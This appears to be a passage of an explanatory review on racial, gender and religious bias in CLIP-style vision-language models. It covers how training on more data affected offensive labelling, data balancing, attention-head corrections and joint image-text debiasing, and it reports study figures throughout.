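Training on a larger dataset can make some results worse. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models of the same design, which other researchers had trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The study used the Chicago Face Database, in which every volunteer wears the same grey T-shirt. For each face, the model had to choose among "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All but "human being" came from OpenAI's test of CLIP.

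| Men labelled "criminal" | Smaller model, 400 million pairs | Smaller model, 2 billion pairs | Larger model, 400 million pairs | Larger model, 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

With more data, the larger model (ViT-L/14) used "criminal" far more often. The smaller one (ViT-B/32) used it less often for everyone, but the drop was much smaller for Black men. The gap between Black and White men grew in both models, from 4 to 16 points in the larger one and from 10 to 46 in the smaller one. In a third model, ViT-B/16, the gap shrank from 26 to 23 points.

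In the larger model, "criminal" mostly replaced another insult, so its rise is less dramatic than it looks. For Black men, the probability of "criminal" rose by 63 points while that of "suspicious person" fell by 65, and that of "human being" barely changed. Results worsened most clearly for women, with the probability of "human being" falling by 56 points for White women and 41 for Latinas.

Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or sentence templates could easily reverse such results. Because the people pictured wear identical T-shirts, clothing can't explain the differences between groups. The test therefore measures what a model associates with faces and hair, and can't show whether more data strengthens a shortcut based on clothing.

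These results are compatible with the correlation Sarridis and colleagues found, because a correlation across many collections doesn't guarantee an improvement between any two of them. In their tests, models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B performed similarly. Average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 60.3% for LAION-400M and 62.2% for LAION-2B, and on CelebA it was 79.0% and 76.0%.

More data also affects the two cases differently. A larger collection will probably include more pickups in cities, which help a model learn what a pickup looks like. It will also include more captions that link certain groups with crime, which strengthen the stereotype. No picture of a face can correct the label "criminal" the way a picture of a pickup in a city corrects a rule about backgrounds.

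LAION-2B is also less strictly filtered. Its compilers lowered the minimum similarity between picture and caption from 0.30 to 0.28, so the comparison can't separate the effect of volume from that of quality. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found more hateful content in the alt text of the larger collection. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), the compilers of LAION-5B removed images they suspected were illegal. They only tagged other potentially harmful images, which made up an estimated 3% of the total.

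Model size may also matter. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, summarise earlier work in which larger models could amplify gender and racial bias when their data were imbalanced. The results for "criminal" fit this, but they include only one large model design.

### Balancing the data

A developer can also choose training pairs so that a group and a label are no longer correlated. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (*CLIP the Bias*, 2024) tested this at Google DeepMind by training more than 150 models, most on a billion pairs each. They distinguish representation bias, where a group is too common or too rare overall, from association bias, where a label, such as an occupation, is more common with one group than with another.

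Their method gives each pair a weight q. Let s be 1 if the pair includes a given group and 0 if it doesn't, let y be 1 if it includes a given occupation, and let π be the share that the group should have. The weights have to satisfy

|average of q × (s − π)| ≤ ε₁

|average of q × (s − π) × y| ≤ ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small tolerances. The first condition brings the group's share of the whole collection close to π, and the second does the same among pairs that include the occupation. If women are half of the people overall and half of the pilots, being a pilot no longer says anything about gender. The researchers used the weights as probabilities of keeping a pair, which let them keep about 90% of the data.

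Headscarves would be harder to balance. In the invented collection, 150 of the 200 pairs with "Muslim" in the caption show a headscarf, compared with 150 of the other 9,800. To make the word and the headscarf independent by deleting pairs, a developer could keep only one of the 150 pairs that have both, or delete 9,600 of the 9,650 that have neither. Either way, the model would falsely learn that headscarves have nothing to do with Islam.

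A less drastic target would be 33%, the real share of Muslims in the pictures who wear headscarves. Keeping 25 of the 150 pairs would bring the share to 25 of 75 and cancel the effect of caption writers' habits. But the developer would have to know the religion of people whose captions don't mention it.

Balancing the training data worked fairly well for gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured representation bias by asking models to choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which give no reason to prefer either. Balanced data reduced the general preference for one answer, even when models saw it only in the last 10% of training. It also weakened the links between gender and occupations, but that effect depended on how long a model trained on balanced data, so a short round of extra training at the end is not enough to remove a stereotype about jobs.

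The researchers also tried to remove proxies. A model might link pilots with men even if the data contain equal numbers of male and female pilots, because a cockpit looks like machinery, which appears with men elsewhere in the data. They had a language model suggest proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase", and balanced gender against those too. This further reduced the general preference for one gender, but it left the links between gender and occupation worse than balancing without proxies did, probably because a single set of weights can't satisfy so many conditions at once. Balancing headscarves, beards, mosques and markets together could cause the same problem.

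Balancing improved image classification but made models worse at matching pictures with captions. It had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of people, who are rare in the classification tests and common in the matching tests. With better-filtered data and SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss, balancing no longer hurt matching. It raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and the success rate for finding COCO captions from 86.0% to 87.1%.

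Much of the bias remained even then. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed the SigLIP models one man and one woman and had them pick which one had a given job. For the most biased occupation, the gap between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, and from 28.4 to 20.5 in a collection of more varied scenes. They conclude that balancing should be combined with other methods.

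### Correcting attention heads

Retraining a model is expensive, so many researchers try to correct an existing one. Yeo and colleagues weakened CLIP's reliance on backgrounds by replacing the output of the attention heads behind it with an average. To find those heads, they took pictures that break the usual pattern and identified the head that contributed most to CLIP's choice of label in each. They then compared how often each head was the top contributor in wrong answers and in right ones. They treated a head as carrying information about the background if it was the top contributor more often in wrong answers, and about the bird if it was the top contributor more often in right ones.

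The method also strengthens the bird heads. A language model lists visual differences between the two kinds of bird, and CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a vector u of length 1. The method then replaces the output z of each bird head with z + (z · u)u, which doubles the part of z that points along u.

CLIP's original training stays as it is, and the same changes apply to every picture. Yeo and colleagues tried the method on three sizes of CLIP:

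| Before and after correction | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 49.7% → 73.3% | 44.5% → 74.6% | 50.3% → 71.3% |
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 72.1% → 74.6% | 72.3% → 84.1% | 69.5% → 74.9% |
| Gender gap, ten most biased occupations | 74.0 → 10.0 points | 54.7 → 18.0 | 67.7 → 27.4 |
| Gender gap, all occupations | 16.3 → 9.4 points | 12.9 → 9.8 | 15.2 → 10.1 |

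The gender gap is the difference in how accurately CLIP recognised an occupation in generated pictures of men and of women. The figures for all occupations are the better guide, because the researchers chose the ten most biased ones for their large gaps before the correction. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also rose after the correction.

The correction did not carry over well to other animals. When Yeo and colleagues reused the background heads from Waterbirds on photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. The gender correction, when reused in searches of FairFace for words such as "evil", nearly halved the gender skew in the smallest model but reduced it only slightly in the other two.

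A correction may also remove an ability that users need. For birds, the heads that recognise a background differ from those that link it with a kind of bird, so a developer can weaken the link and keep most of the recognition. But for gender, the same heads handle both the recognition and the link. If headscarves are like gender, a correction that stopped CLIP from labelling the nun "Muslim" could also make it worse at finding headscarves.

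This method requires pictures with known right answers. To sort pictures of women in headscarves by religion, a developer would have to ask the women, because guessing from appearance would build the shortcut into the correction. No picture provides a right answer about whether someone is honest, so the developer would have to find the attention heads using a different question and hope that the correction also worked for honesty.

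### When one bias falls and another rises

A correction aimed at one kind of bias can leave others unchanged or make them worse. Hamidieh and colleagues compared four CLIP models, including DebiasCLIP, which other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. For each word, they measured how evenly the 100 best-matching faces were spread across groups. DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. The reverse was true of a large model trained on LAION-2B.

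Associations with individual words also changed. OpenAI's original CLIP associated "ambitious" and "rich" most strongly with East Asian people. In DebiasCLIP, the gap between White men and White women shrank for both words, but both became more strongly associated with White people overall. The gender gap for "terrorist" grew among Middle Eastern people, because the word became even more strongly associated with men and less strongly with women.

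Hamidieh and colleagues compare this with the "Whac-A-Mole" problem, described in the 2023 paper by Zhiheng Li and colleagues that introduced UrbanCars. In that problem, a classifier that can no longer use one shortcut relies more on another. Likewise, a model that can no longer use the headscarf as a cue might rely more on a long dress or a mosque in the background.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the original CLIP was a ViT-B/32 model and DebiasCLIP was based on ViT-B/16, which divides pictures into smaller patches. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) reports that, before any correction, ViT-B/16 had a gender skew of 0.218 on FairFace, compared with 0.138 for ViT-B/32. Some of the changes that Hamidieh and colleagues found may therefore come from the different starting model.

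### Correcting pictures and words together

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain why many corrections make CLIP less accurate. CLIP's image and text vectors can both carry information about gender, but most earlier methods removed it from only one of the two, so the vectors no longer lined up. The biases also differ between images and text. In one set of tests, CLIP's image vectors linked men with careers, while the significant biases in its text vectors concerned race and gender in relation to science.

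Their own method keeps CLIP fixed and trains a small additional network to estimate the part of each vector that carries bias, which the method then subtracts:

corrected vector = original vector − estimated bias

Training is meant to make the bias the network finds in a picture resemble the bias it finds in the matching text, so that subtracting both keeps the image and text vectors aligned. It is also meant to bring descriptions that differ only in gender closer together, such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer", while still matching dancers with pictures of dancing.

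With ViT-B/16, the correction lowered the gender skew in searches of FairFace from 0.218 to 0.080. In a single search of equally many men and women, the favoured gender's share of the results would fall from about 62% to about 54%. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 68.1%. An earlier method that corrected only the text reduced the skew only to 0.161 and lowered accuracy to 65.1%.

Zhang and colleagues write that their method lowers classification and retrieval performance by less than one percentage point, but some of their results show a larger drop. The model's success rate at finding the picture that matched a caption fell from 85.5% to 84.3% after the gender correction and to 83.8% after a similar correction for race. Captions often mention a man or a woman, so a model that is less sensitive to gender may find the right picture less often.

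The improvement almost disappeared in FACET's photographs of whole people, where the gender skew fell only from 0.478 to 0.446. The network had learned from pictures of faces, which show few of the clothes, tools and settings that also indicate gender, so it may have missed those cues. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to remove shortcuts based on dress or surroundings. The correction was also weaker when it targeted several biases at once. The age skew on FairFace fell from 0.657 to 0.608 when the method targeted age alone, but only to 0.649 when it targeted gender, age and race together.

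Applying the same approach to religion would bring "a Muslim wedding" and "a Hindu wedding" closer together. That might stop a search for "honest person" from favouring one religion, but it would make it harder for a couple to find pictures of weddings like their own. Using the correction only for searches that don't mention religion would partly avoid this problem.

### Newer models

Newer generative models may improve without a correction aimed at a particular shortcut. In Kolli and colleagues' tests of edited faces, Gemma 4 responded less strongly to changes in appearance than Gemma 3. An edit shifted Gemma 4's answers by at least 25 percentage points in 13% of cases, compared with 30% for Gemma 3. The differences in answers between unedited faces were also smaller, by 22% for age, 23% for body type, 32% for ethnicity and 30% for gender.

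Shifts in judgments of personality shrank by up to 58%, while shifts in judgments of wealth, education, style and similar qualities shrank by only 42%. This second group had depended most on clothes and grooming in the older model. The smaller improvement may be partly because clothes are some evidence of wealth, so training a model to be accurate does less to stop it from using them to judge wealth than to judge honesty.

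The cause of the improvement is unclear because the compact Gemma 4 model and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model differ in size as well as generation, and probably in training data. The smaller shifts in Gemma 4's answers also don't prove that the cues have no effect on it, because the probabilities behind the answers can change without changing the answer counts. Comparing those probabilities in models of the same size would show whether worn clothes affect the newer model less.
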